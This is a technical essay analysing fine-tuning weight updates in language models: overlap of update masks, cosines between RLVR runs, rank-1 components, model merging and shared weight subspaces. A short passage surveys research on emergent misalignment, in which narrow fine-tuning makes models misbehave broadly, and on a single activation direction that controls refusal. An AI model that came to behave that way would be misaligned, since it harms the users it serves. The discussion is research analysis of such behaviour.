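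Rotation also alters the sizes of individual weights. Take two weights of 0.03 and 0.001 in the same row and rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$\frac{0.03+0.001}{\sqrt2} = 0.0219, \qquad \frac{0.03-0.001}{\sqrt2} = 0.0205$$

A weight near 0.001 has to change by about 0.000004 for the change to register in bf16. After the rotation, both new weights have to change by about 0.00006. If the run moves each weight by 0.00001, the stored value of the weight near 0.001 changes in the original model, but neither new weight changes in the rotated one, even though the layer computes the same function and has the same singular values in both. Adam also takes a different path after a rotation, because it scales each weight's step separately.

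One could check the effect of the permutation by reversing it in the masks. In layer 20, the query and key projections were only permuted, so the original position of each mask entry is known. Moving the entries back and recalculating the overlap would show whether the changes followed the weights to their new positions. If the overlap returned to its usual level, relabelling would explain the collapse, and the experiment would not favour geometry over the other explanations. This outcome is likely, because neither the network's function nor Adam depends on the order of the heads. If the overlap did not return, the cause would have to involve the positions themselves, which none of the three explanations predicts.

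Even a full recovery wouldn't separate the explanations, because a permutation moves weight sizes, singular vectors and any functional core together. Rotation is more likely to separate them, because it changes individual weight sizes while preserving the function and the singular values. One could fine-tune the same rotated model twice and compare the overlap between the two masks with a baseline matched on the new weight sizes. If rounding is the main cause, the changes should concentrate on the weights that are small after the rotation, and the overlap should be close to the baseline.

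## Whether the updates point in the same direction

Two runs can change exactly the same weights and still have orthogonal updates (at right angles to each other), as in the four-weight example. Wu and colleagues report that the updates of separately trained RLVR models are nearly orthogonal, and conclude that each run finds its own shortcut. But nearly orthogonal updates can still have a small part in common, and their counts of agreeing and opposing changes suggest that these do.

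### Cosine and sign agreement

A few large changes can dominate cosine similarity. Sign agreement ignores the size of changes and measures the share of weights changed in both runs that moved in the same direction. Two unrelated updates agree on about half of these weights.

If all the changes in a run have the same size, a simple formula connects the two measures. Let run A change a share $p$ of the weights and run B a share $q$, with a share $c$ changed in both and a sign agreement of $a$. Then

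$$\cos(\delta^A,\delta^B) = \frac{c\,(2a-1)}{\sqrt{pq}}$$

In the seed comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues, each run changed 36.7% of the weights, and 22.2% changed in both. If all changes were the same size, the cosine similarity between the two updates would be 0.60 when every shared change had the same sign in both runs, and 0 when only half did. The overlap therefore limits how similar the updates can be, but it doesn't determine whether they point in the same direction. Real changes vary in size, so these values are only rough estimates.

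Two random directions in a space of $d$ weights typically have a cosine within about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of zero, which is about 0.0003 for a matrix with ten million entries.

### Cosines between RLVR models

Wu and colleagues measured the cosine between updates layer by layer for two pairs of public models. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview and RLinf-math-1.5B both start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Qwen-2.5-7B-MATH-RL and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Oat-Zero both start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The cosines are close to zero in nearly every layer of both pairs.

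They say that SFT models, by contrast, converge along shared principal directions. But their cosine comparison covers only the two RLVR pairs, so it can't show that SFT models differ. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* has the best evidence so far on whether they do. In its seed comparison, the main directions of SFT runs of one Qwen model overlapped about as much as those of its DPO runs.

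The paired models also differ in more than their seed. The two 7B models used different algorithms. The list of models describes the training data for all four only as "Math" and omits the datasets, prompt formats and run lengths. Wu and colleagues suggest that the orthogonality comes from randomness in reinforcement learning and from the variety of reasoning patterns that emerge, but different data or prompts could produce it just as well. Telling these causes apart would require two runs that differ only in seed.

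#### Counting the agreements

For some pairs, Wu and colleagues also give the share of weights that both models changed and the share that they changed in opposite directions. These figures are enough to calculate the sign agreement and estimate the cosine. Every share below is a fraction of all the weights in the model.

| Pair | Changed in each | Changed in both | Opposite directions | Sign agreement | Estimated cosine |
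|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-MATH-RL and Oat-Zero | 14.3%, 23.3% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 51.4% | 0.02 |
| DeepScaleR and DeepCoder | 22.6%, 29.7% | 18.5% | 1.9% | 89.6% | 0.56 |

The 7B pair fits the description of near-orthogonal updates, with signs agreeing at 51.4% of the nearly 900 million positions that both models changed. If the signs were independent coin tosses, the agreement would be within a few thousandths of a percentage point of 50%. The small excess therefore probably reflects something the two updates have in common.

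The DeepScaleR and DeepCoder updates are far from orthogonal, although one model trained on mathematics and the other on code. The two models seem more likely to be related than to have independently found a strong common direction across subjects. DeepScaleR also conflicts very rarely with E1-Math-1.5B, another mathematics model, at 0.56% of all weights, but it conflicts with RLinf-math at 6.48%. If every RLVR run from this base had a strong common direction, DeepScaleR and RLinf-math should share it too. A model trained from DeepScaleR would inherit its changes and so rarely conflict with it.

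Wu and colleagues list the distilled model as the base of all these models, so the explanation remains a guess. It also affects the mask comparisons, because DeepScaleR and DeepCoder are two of the five models that Zhu and colleagues compare. Like the two versions of NV-ProRL, this pair may not be independent.

### What a cosine near zero can hide

The calculation in the "small common part" example works for any number of weights. If both updates have length 1, and their individual parts are at right angles to each other and to the common part $s$, the cosine is $\lVert s\rVert^2$. If the common part has 10% of each update's length, the cosine is 0.01. For a matrix of ten million entries, that is about 30 times the typical chance value, though it would look like zero on a chart with an axis from −1 to 1.

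| Length of the common part | Cosine |
|---|---|
| 3% of each update | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.01 |
| 13% | 0.02 |
| 32% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

By this calculation, the cosine of about 0.02 estimated for the 7B pair would correspond to a common part with 13% of each update's length. Two updates may therefore share a part even when their cosine looks like zero. Checking this requires the actual numbers, so that the cosine can be compared with the spread expected by chance.

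Averaging many updates would make a common part easier to see, because the common part keeps its length while the individual parts partly cancel. Averaging over $N$ runs shrinks the individual part by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$. If the common part were 10% as long as the individual part in a single run, the two would be equally long in an average over about 100 runs.

A cosine above the chance level doesn't prove that the runs learned anything in common. Many training setups use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step and so pushes all runs from one base model in the same direction. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a weight decay of 0.1, a thousand steps shrink each weight by 0.01%. Yu and colleagues found that DeepScaleR's update was only 0.0725% of the size of its weights. In an update that small, weight decay at these settings would make up about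 14% of the length and add about 0.02 to the cosine, if float32 storage preserved such small changes. A fair test should subtract the effect of weight decay before looking for a common direction.

#### A calibrated measurement

*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) compares the cosine between two models' updates with lower and upper reference points. McClendon trained both models from Qwen3-8B, using the same LoRA settings, on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across simulated apps. One model trained on only the easiest tasks and the other on only medium-difficulty tasks.

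The two updates overlapped at about 65% of the changed positions, but their cosine was only 0.06 to 0.10. This is still far above chance, since two random LoRA updates of the same shape had a cosine below 0.0001. Two checkpoints of one run reached about 0.8. A cosine of 0.10 corresponds to a shared component about a third as long as each update. The cosine between the two updates rose during training, from 0.002 after the first iteration to 0.103 after the ninth.

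The signs agreed at 51.9% of the common positions, which McClendon describes as chance. But if two sets of changes follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, their sign agreement is

$$a = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

and a correlation of 0.06 gives exactly 51.9%. The sign agreement and the cosine therefore show the same weak alignment. Sign agreement is just a less sensitive way to express it.

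LoRA itself complicates the interpretation. It writes each update as a product $BA$, where $A$ starts at random values and $B$ starts at zero. Early in training, if $G$ is the gradient for the full matrix, the update is roughly proportional to

$$G A^{\mathsf T} A$$

With a LoRA rank of 16, this keeps only the part of $G$ that lies along 16 random input directions. Two runs with different random starts keep different parts, so for a matrix with 4,096 inputs, their expected cosine would be only about 16/4,096, or 0.004, even if $G$ were identical. A cosine of 0.10 between the two AppWorld models would therefore be surprisingly high if they started from different random matrices, but modest if they started from the same one.

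The reference points don't resolve this. Random updates show only what to expect when two runs have nothing in common, and checkpoints from one run share the same random start. Resolving it would require comparing two runs on the same tasks with different seeds, but McClendon trained each model with only one seed.

### Whether a small part could carry the behaviour

A shared part that makes up 10% of an update would matter little if it didn't affect the model's answers. Work on the structure of single updates suggests that a small part can have a large effect, though usually only after being scaled up.

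Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, used singular value decomposition to extract the largest pattern from each update matrix:

$$\Delta W^{(1)} = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\mathsf T}$$

The rank-1 component of an update responds to one input direction, $v_1$, and writes to one output direction, $u_1$. Researchers scaled this component up to the norm of the full update, then added it to the base model in place of that update. Across several models and reinforcement learning algorithms, the resulting models averaged 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. The researchers call this rank-1 dominance.

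The 99% figure is a ratio of accuracies, so it overstates how much of the improvement the component recovers. If the base model scores 60% and the trained model 80%, a rank-1 model with 99% of the trained model's accuracy scores 79.2% and recovers 96% of the improvement. That would still be a remarkable amount for such a small part of the update.

In a model trained with DAPO, the rank-1 component had 19.3% of the update's length before enlargement. The largest rank-1 component of a random matrix with 4,096 rows and columns would have only about 3% of the matrix's length, so noise alone doesn't explain the component's size. But it had to be made about five times as large to match the update's full length. In a separate test that varied the component's length, accuracy rose quickly as the component grew and peaked at about 70% of the full length. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the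 Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, write that without enlargement the component would be too small to take effect.

Adding only a common part with 10% of the length to the base model would therefore probably do little, but in a trained model that part acts together with the rest of the update. Cai and colleagues also tested other large components individually. Several improved reasoning considerably, although each is orthogonal to the rank-1 component. So two updates with a cosine of exactly zero can produce similar improvements, and near-orthogonal RLVR models may have learned much the same behaviour through different changes.

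Small changes might be enough because much of the improvement may come from how an answer begins. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues had the base model continue from the first 20 tokens of the rank-1 model's answers, and it came close to the performance of the fully trained model. If the opening matters that much, the update doesn't have to rebuild the model's mathematical ability, and many different changes to the weights may produce a better opening.

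#### Rank-1 components in supervised training

The same method failed for SFT. With the enlarged rank-1 component in place of the full SFT update, Qwen3-8B-Base kept only 2.5% of the SFT model's accuracy on a mathematics test. Cai and colleagues conclude that rank-1 dominance is characteristic of reinforcement learning, but the sizes of the updates may instead explain the result. The SFT updates had an average length of 10.75, compared with 0.01 for DAPO, so the enlarged SFT component was about a thousand times longer. A reinforcement learning run from the same base model scored 62% on the test after 5% of its training, so the base model can presumably solve many of these problems. The near-zero accuracy therefore suggests that the enlarged component damaged the model. A fairer comparison would match the lengths of the two components.

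Enlarging reinforcement learning updates can also cause harm. Ye and colleagues replaced the updates of several models with their enlarged rank-1 components and tested abilities outside mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-R1's score on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge, fell from 77.4 to 73.2. They infer that the discarded components preserve such abilities. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, presumably the base model, scores 78.3 without any of those components. If it is the base, the loss must come from the enlarged component.

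These experiments each examine a single fine-tuning run, so they show that one direction can have a large effect, but not that separate runs share a direction.

### Directions in weights and in activations

Two orthogonal weight updates can still have a common effect inside the network. An activation is the vector that a layer produces while the model processes text, typically a few thousand numbers long. An activation direction is a direction in the space of these vectors, which has far fewer dimensions than the space of weight updates.

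For two rank-1 updates, the cosine is a product:

$$\cos(u v^{\mathsf T},\, u' v'^{\mathsf T}) = \cos(u,u')\,\cos(v,v')$$

If the two output directions have a cosine of 0.5 and the two input directions have a cosine of 0.02, the updates have a cosine of 0.01. The updates push the layer's output in similar directions but respond to different inputs. The layer-by-layer cosines that Wu and colleagues report can't distinguish this case from one in which the updates are unrelated.

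Ye and colleagues trained a rank-1 LoRA update with GRPO and compared it with the rank-1 component of a full training run on the same dataset. The overall cosine similarity was close to zero in every layer, but the output directions were consistently closer to each other than the input directions were. They take this as a sign that reinforcement learning mainly adjusts which outputs the model prefers.

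LoRA could also cause the asymmetry. In the standard setup, the input side of a LoRA update starts with random values, while the output side starts at zero and takes its direction from the gradient. We would therefore expect the output direction to agree better with a full run. Comparing two full runs with different seeds would avoid this problem.

#### Emergent misalignment

The clearest claims that separate fine-tuning runs converge come from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (Arturi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes subspaces of the weights that are shared across tasks in such models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) ties the behaviour to a subspace that the model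 already has before fine-tuning. It also cites Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), who found that removing one direction from a model's activations stops it from refusing requests, and that adding that direction makes it refuse.

Even if one activation direction controlled misbehaviour in several fine-tuned models, their weight updates could be orthogonal. The rank-1 formula allows this because each update could trigger that direction from different inputs. Shared subspaces in the weights would be stronger evidence of a common update, but updates in the same subspace could still have opposite signs, since a subspace contains both a direction and its reverse.

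Convergence in these models would count against the idea that separate fine-tuning runs are always orthogonal, but it wouldn't contradict the RLVR results. Runs that end in the same broad misbehaviour have learned something in common almost by definition, while two mathematics models may improve in different ways. A fair comparison would measure the same cosines, with the same chance baseline, on narrow SFT runs and RLVR runs from one base model.

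### Merging as evidence

Wu and colleagues support their account with merging experiments. They averaged the weights of two models and tested the result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MATH, a harder set. These are their results for plain averaging, with accuracies in percent:

| Pair | GSM8K, each model | GSM8K, merged | MATH, each model | MATH, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
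| 7B RLVR (MATH-RL, Oat-Zero) | 87.3, 90.8 | 82.4 | 72.5, 80.1 | 63.0 |
| 7B SFT (Aryabhata-1.0, Satori-SFT-7B) | 86.8, 86.2 | 94.2 | 71.5, 45.5 | 71.9 |
| 1.5B RLVR (DeepScaleR, RLinf-math) | 58.6, 67.2 | 55.6 | 52.8, 67.5 | 47.3 |
| 1.5B SFT (lul-SFT, MiniMath) | 60.1, 76.6 | 70.1 | 40.8, 57.2 | 45.3 |

Both RLVR pairs lose accuracy when merged. The merged 7B model falls below the base model, which scores 86.0% on GSM8K and 71.5% on MATH. The SFT results are mixed. Wu and colleagues measure gains against the average of the two parents' scores. By that measure, the 7B SFT pair gains 13 points on MATH, but only because one parent is weak. The merged model barely beats the better parent. The 1.5B SFT pair gains a little on GSM8K and loses on MATH.

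Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. DeepCoder solves 57.3% of the MATH problems but only 4.8% of the much easier GSM8K problems, which suggests that the scoring often failed to find its answer in the text. A merge that disturbs the answer format could therefore lower the score without reducing reasoning ability. Plain averaging of DeepScaleR with RLinf-math gives the same scores on both tests, 55.64% and 47.34%, as plain averaging of DeepScaleR with E1-Math. Two different merged models are unlikely to match on both tests, so one of these entries may be a copying error.

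#### Orthogonal updates that merge well

Even if the losses are real, orthogonality is an odd explanation for them, because averaging two orthogonal updates halves each one without cancelling either. Researchers who study merging generally treat low similarity as an advantage. As McClendon notes, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), who introduced task vectors in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, linked low cosines between updates to less interference.

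McClendon also tested merging the two AppWorld models. The base model completed 6.6% of the 168 test tasks, and the two specialists completed 12.5% and 13.7%. The two merged models, each made with a different method, completed 14.3% and 15.5%, close to the 16.1% of a model trained jointly on both sets of tasks. With so few tasks, none of the differences among the trained models is statistically significant. On a finer measure, the average share of checks passed per task, the merged models scored 0.45 and 0.46, about the average of the two specialists (0.38 and 0.52) and clearly below the jointly trained model (0.54). Merging therefore lowered performance somewhat, but it caused nothing like the collapse that Wu and colleagues report, even though the updates were nearly orthogonal in both studies.

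The sign conflicts may explain more of the loss. Wu and colleagues propose a merging method that treats weights with opposite changes separately. For each of these weights, it keeps only the change from the model whose output is more sensitive to that weight. On the 7B RLVR pair, this raised accuracy from 82.4% to 86.6% on GSM8K and from 63.0% to 70.8% on MATH. Without the sensitivity rule, the method scored 82.9% and 63.5%, hardly better than plain averaging, so the choice of which change to keep seems to matter a great deal. Even the improved merge scores only about as well as the base model, so most of the two runs' gains are still lost.

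#### Agents with different skills

Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, merged three agents that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. CURE writes code, ToolRL calls software tools, and MemAgent handles long documents. The agents averaged 49.4, 54.2 and 57.8 over twelve tests from all three fields. Adding their scaled updates to the base model gave an average of 58.3, and the best earlier merging method gave 63.3.

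Wu and colleagues write that these agents' updates are relatively dense, like those of SFT models, and that the merging method designed for them doesn't generalise to highly sparse RLVR models. The description fits ToolRL and MemAgent, which changed 46.2% and 54.3% of the weights, but not CURE, which changed only 3.2%. CURE's coding skill still appears to survive simple merging. On the coding part of LiveBench, the simple merge scored 38.1%, compared with 37.7% for CURE and 28.4% for the base model. But MemAgent, which wasn't specialised for coding, scored 39.3%, so the merged model's coding ability may come partly from MemAgent.

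Yuan and colleagues' Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM) treats a weight as shared if at least two agents changed it and as unique if only one did. RAM averages the shared changes and keeps the unique ones at full strength. A variant, RAM+, enlarges the unique changes by up to 20%. RAM scored 64.8 on average and RAM+ scored 66.6.

"Shared" refers here only to position. RAM averages two changes to the same weight even if they have opposite signs, so a large shared region doesn't mean that the agents learned anything in common. Much of the region also arises by chance:

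| Agent | Weights changed | Share of these also changed by another agent | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE (coding) | 3.2% | 93.7% | 75.4% |
| ToolRL (tools) | 46.2% | 59.2% | 55.8% |
| MemAgent (memory) | 54.3% | 52.5% | 47.9% |

Only CURE is far above chance. The shares imply that ToolRL and MemAgent changed between 26% and 27% of the weights in common, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The correlation between their masks is therefore below 0.1, much weaker than in the earlier comparisons of separate runs.

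Yuan and colleagues added only one agent's unique changes to the base model. Performance improved in that agent's field and hardly changed in the others. The unique changes helped much less when scaled down to a third of their strength. So part of each agent's skill lies in weights that training the other two did not change. For CURE, these are only 6.3% of the weights changed in training, or about 0.2% of the model. Adding each agent's shared changes without its unique ones would show how much skill the shared weights carry.

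## Whether many fine-tuned models share a small set of directions

Cosine similarity compares two updates at a time, so it can miss what a whole collection has in common. Hundreds of updates could be combinations of the same few directions even if no two point the same way. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) examine more than 1,200 models and conclude that networks of one architecture converge to a shared low-dimensional subspace, whatever their task, data or starting weights. Their LoRA adapters give this conclusion some support. For fully fine-tuned models, their method doesn't subtract the base weights, so most of what the models share could be the base model itself.

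### Orthogonal updates in a small space

Suppose two runs change a matrix with two rows and three columns:

$$\delta^A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2 & 2\\ 1 & 2 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta^B = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2 & 2\\ -1 & -2 & -2\end{pmatrix}$$

The dot product is 9 − 9 = 0, so the updates are orthogonal. But all four rows are multiples of (1, 2, 2), so one direction describes them all.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such directions. One stacks the vectors as the rows of a table, subtracts the average row, and applies singular value decomposition. If the singular values are $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, component $i$ explains a share of the variance equal to

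$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

For the four rows above, the first component explains 100% of the variance. If a few components explain most of the variance in a large collection, the vectors lie close to a space of few dimensions.

The result depends on what each row of the table contains. If each row is a whole update flattened into one vector, $N$ updates span at most $N$ directions, or $N-1$ after subtracting the average, so five models always fit into four components. Fifty unrelated updates of equal size would split the variance about equally among 49 components, so the top ten would explain about 20% of it by chance.

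The pairwise cosines also limit how small a space the whole updates can fit into. The table of all cosines between $N$ updates has eigenvalues that add up to $N$. If the updates lie in $k$ dimensions, at most $k$ of these eigenvalues are non-zero, so their squares add up to at least $N^2/k$. The squares also add up to $N + N(N-1)c^2$, where $c$ is the typical (root-mean-square) cosine between different updates. So

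$$k \;\ge\; \frac{N}{1+(N-1)c^2}$$

For 500 updates, this gives:

| Typical cosine | Smallest possible number of dimensions |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 417 |
| 0.10 | 84 |
| 0.25 | 16 |

The estimated cosine between the updates of the two 7B RLVR models in the previous section was about 0.02. If that is typical, RLVR updates treated as whole vectors can't all lie in a space of a few dozen dimensions.

Stacking the rows of the matrices, as in the example, is a weaker test, because updates can share row directions and still differ in many other ways. If every row of a 4,096 by 4,096 update lies in a given 16-dimensional space, the update still has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers that can vary freely. Two random updates with rows in the same space typically have a cosine of about 0.004, so updates can be nearly orthogonal even when they share a small set of row directions.

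### What Kaushik and colleagues measured

For each matrix in the network, Kaushik and colleagues pool the rows from all the models and apply PCA. In some experiments they do the same for the columns. The number of components can therefore be as large as the width of the matrix, regardless of the number of models, so the limit of $N$ directions for $N$ models doesn't explain their results.

The largest collections are 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, each trained on a different language task, and about 500 Vision Transformers, which classify images. The others are 50 LLaMA3-8B models, 177 GPT-2 models, eight Flan-T5 models and several smaller sets of image networks. Nearly all of the training is supervised. A few of the LLaMA models have names that suggest DPO, but the collections offer little evidence about RLVR.

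To test whether the space extends to new models, they leave some models out when they compute the directions. They then rebuild each omitted model by projecting its weights onto those directions, without further training:

| Models used to find the directions | Measure | Original held-out models | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 Vision Transformers | accuracy | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| 450 Mistral LoRA adapters | Rouge-L | 73.7 | 72.3 |
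| 8 ResNet-50 image classifiers | accuracy | 81.0% | 77.9% |
| 19 StyleGAN2 image generators | Inception Score | 3.208 | 3.204 |

Rouge-L measures how closely an answer matches the wording of a reference answer, and the Inception Score rates generated images. The ResNet figures are averages over five targets, each rebuilt from eight other models using enough components to explain 80% of the variance. When the components explain 95% of the variance, the rebuilt ResNets reach 80.9%.

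#### How many directions

For the Mistral adapters, Kaushik and colleagues write that most of the information lies in 16 or fewer directions in every layer. They show how the variance decays mainly in plots, and some of their other figures suggest that accurate reconstruction takes more than 16 directions.

The shared representation of the 500 adapters reportedly needs 19 times less memory. Each adapter has rank 16, so a factor with a width of 4,096 holds 65,536 numbers. With 16 shared directions, each adapter would need only 256 coefficients per factor, and memory use would fall about 170-fold, counting the storage for the shared directions. A 19-fold saving corresponds to about 140 directions. The savings for the Flan-T5 models also suggest more than 16 directions. Keeping 90% of the variance saves 85% of the storage, while 16 directions would save about 98%. If only one side of each matrix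 is compressed, an 85% saving corresponds to roughly 100 of 768 directions.

A hundred directions out of several hundred or several thousand is still a small share, but these numbers make the Vision Transformer result hard to interpret. Kaushik and colleagues describe rebuilding the held-out models from a 16-dimensional space. If they applied the row method to the full weights, each rebuilt matrix would have a rank of at most 17 out of 768 and would have to reproduce the base weights as well as the update. A loss of only 3.5 percentage points would then be surprising.

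For the LLaMA models, they point out that most components each explain less than 0.001 of the variance. This is true of any matrix with 4,096 components, because the shares add up to 1, so at most 1,000 components can reach 0.001. With completely random rows, every component would explain about 0.00024. One of their rules for choosing components has a related problem. It discards every component that explains less than 0.01, so at most 100 can pass, and the discarded ones could together explain most of the variance.

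### Whether the base weights were subtracted

A LoRA adapter contains only the update, so the Mistral results don't include the base weights. The other language models and the Vision Transformers are different, because Kaushik and colleagues decompose their full weights. They do subtract an average before the PCA, but it is an average over all models and all rows:

$$\mu_j = \frac{1}{Mn}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W^{(m)}_{ij}$$

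Here $M$ is the number of models and $n$ is the number of rows. This gives one number per column, which is far too little to remove the base matrix. If the models share base weights $W_0$, what remains for the PCA is

$$W^{(m)} - \mu = (W_0 - \mu) + \delta^{(m)}$$

The first term is the same for every model and usually much larger than the second. Yu and colleagues measured an SFT run in which the update was 0.828% of the size of the weights, so it would contribute about 0.007% of the squared size. With updates that small, the variance plot for 50 fine-tuned LLaMA models would look almost the same as the plot for 50 copies of one LLaMA model. It would mostly reflect the base matrix and give almost no evidence about whether the updates resemble each other.

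Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that their centring differs from that in the idealised case they analyse, where they subtract the average model, position by position, which removes the base weights. They also state that their main theorem concerns how accurately one can estimate a shared subspace from a limited number of models, and doesn't imply that a small shared subspace exists.

To find a shared core, it is better to subtract the base model from each fine-tuned model and skip any further centring, so that changes common to all runs stay in the data. Subtracting the average model would remove those changes. If every run made exactly the same change, nothing would remain.

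The held-out test has the same weakness. A new fine-tune of the same base model contains $W_0$, so directions that describe $W_0$ well will rebuild most of the new model's weights even if its update has nothing in common with the others. The decomposition also leaves out the first and last layers, which differ between tasks. A rebuilt image classifier may therefore keep its own trained output layer, which could account for much of its accuracy. A better test would project only the held-out model's update onto the shared directions, add the projection to the base model, and compare the result with the base model using the same output layer.

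#### How varied the collections are

Many of the Vision Transformers are probably fine-tunes of the same public model, although Kaushik and colleagues describe them as having varied initialisations. A large number have names beginning "vit-base-patch16-224", often followed by "finetuned" and the name of a dataset. More than half of the GPT-2 models on their list belong to one uploader's series, with names that refer to software projects. The list also includes the original GPT-2. Similarity within such a collection is weaker evidence of a universal pattern than similarity among the same number of independently trained models.

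The nine ResNet-50 models avoid the problem of a common base because each started from random weights. But their shared directions describe kernels, the small filters these networks use to process images, which are much smaller than a row of a weight matrix. Kaushik and colleagues treat each kernel as one vector. A 3 by 3 kernel has only nine numbers, so nine directions can reproduce any such kernel exactly. A 1 by 1 kernel has one number, so one direction is enough, and these kernels hold about half the weights of a ResNet-50. At the 80% setting, each model still has 2.1 million coefficients of its own. The result suggests that independently trained networks use similar small image patterns, which is a much narrower claim than that whole models lie in a small common space.

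### What a random control would give

The Mistral adapters are the strongest part of the evidence, so their result should be compared with chance. Suppose 500 adapters of rank 16 had rows pointing in random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The top 16 components would explain about 1% of the variance if all the rows were equally long, and about 6% if one row in each adapter were much longer than the rest. If 16 directions hold most of the variance in the Mistral adapters, those adapters have far more in common than chance predicts.

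Kaushik and colleagues use a different control. They rebuild the adapters from the components ranked just below the top ones, which they call the secondary subspace, and performance drops sharply. This shows that the top components matter more than the later ones. But PCA orders components by how much variance they explain, so the same drop would probably occur in any collection with uneven variance.

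A more informative control would rotate the rows of each adapter by a different random rotation and repeat the PCA. The rotations preserve each adapter's singular values but destroy any directions the adapters share. The difference between the original and rotated results would measure the shared structure.

#### Shared starting values

LoRA's starting values could also create common directions. The factor $A$ starts at random values and $B$ starts at zero. If every adapter's training run used the same random seed, all 500 copies of $A$ would begin with the same 16 rows. Unless training changed those rows a great deal, PCA would find about 16 dominant directions in $A$, which is also the number that Kaushik and colleagues report. With different seeds, the random starting values would spread the variance over many directions.

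The factor $B$ doesn't have this problem, so it provides a better test. The safest choice would be the product $BA$, which is the actual update. Kaushik and colleagues note that one can change both factors without changing their product, since for any invertible matrix $R$

$$BA = (BR)(R^{-1}A)$$

Their results therefore describe the factors as the training software happened to store them. They suggest analysing the product as an alternative.

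#### More adapters give a better reconstruction

The number of adapters needed is also informative. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt adapters for nine held-out tasks, using directions from collections of different sizes:

| Adapters used to find the directions | Rouge-L on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| 50 | 55.8 |
| 150 | 66.1 |
| 250 | 71.9 |
| 450 | 72.3 |
| Original adapters | 73.7 |

They interpret the table as evidence of diminishing returns, which fits the small gain after 250 adapters. But 50 adapters already supply 800 rows per factor, which should be enough to find the directions fairly accurately if all tasks used the same 16. The large gain between 50 and 250 adapters suggests that new tasks also depend on directions that only some of the other adapters use. Judging the scores fully would also require Mistral's score with no adapter, since part of the 55.8 comes from the base model.

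Full fine-tuning runs seem to share less than they would if their updates lay mostly in one universal space. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, the 16 main output directions of supervised SmolLM2 runs on different data overlapped more than chance predicts, but they were far from nearly coinciding, as would be expected if one 16-dimensional space held most of every update.

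### Why row directions might recur

There is a simple reason to expect some common directions. When a matrix multiplies an input vector $x$, its gradient for that input is

$$\nabla_W = g\,x^{\mathsf T}$$

where $g$ describes how the loss would change with the matrix's output. Every row of this gradient is a multiple of $x$. With plain gradient descent and no weight decay, the rows of the whole update are therefore combinations of the inputs that the matrix received during training. If the base model's activations lie mostly along a few directions, updates from different runs will tend to use those directions too, even when the tasks have little in common. Adam weakens this connection because it rescales each weight's step separately.

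Kaushik and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, two networks trained on data from the same source end up with similar subspaces. The proof assumes that training makes each layer's main weight directions match the main directions of its inputs, which they describe as unproven for nonlinear networks in general. In fine-tuned models, this mechanism would mean that the shared directions come from the base model and its inputs, much as weight size can explain why runs change the same positions.

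However, runs can share a direction without having similar update masks, because a single direction can have non-zero entries in all 4,096 columns.

### The rank of a single update

The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. It shows how many independent directions a single update uses, and for RLVR it looks very different from the small spaces in the LoRA results. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated the average rank of the update matrices in four models:

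| Model | Method | Rank, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B | DPO | 99.8% |
| Eurus 7B | PRIME | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | 99.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | KTO | 99.2% |

They conclude that the changes, although sparse, span almost everything the matrices can represent, unlike the low-rank updates of LoRA.

Almost any scattered change has full rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has full rank even if its only non-zero entries are those on the diagonal, which make up 0.02% of the total. Changing a random 20% of the entries would almost certainly give full rank too. If the optimiser's update has rank 1 but rounding to bf16 removes some of the changes and enlarges others, the stored update will have a much higher rank.

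Exact rank also ignores how large the singular values are. Take

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1.001\end{pmatrix}$$

Its singular values are about 2.0005 and 0.0005. The exact rank is 2, although the matrix barely differs from one of rank 1.

Effective rank corrects for this by giving small singular values little weight. One common definition is

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

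It equals the exact rank when all the non-zero singular values are the same, and approaches 1 when one of them dominates. For the matrix above, it is about 1.002.

#### Effective rank with different optimisers

In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues report the effective rank of GRPO updates to two Qwen3 models, apparently as a percentage of the maximum. It was between 87.0 and 88.5 with AdamW, and between 23.6 and 26.1 with SGD. The SGD runs scored about as well on mathematics, so the task may not need the additional directions in the AdamW updates.

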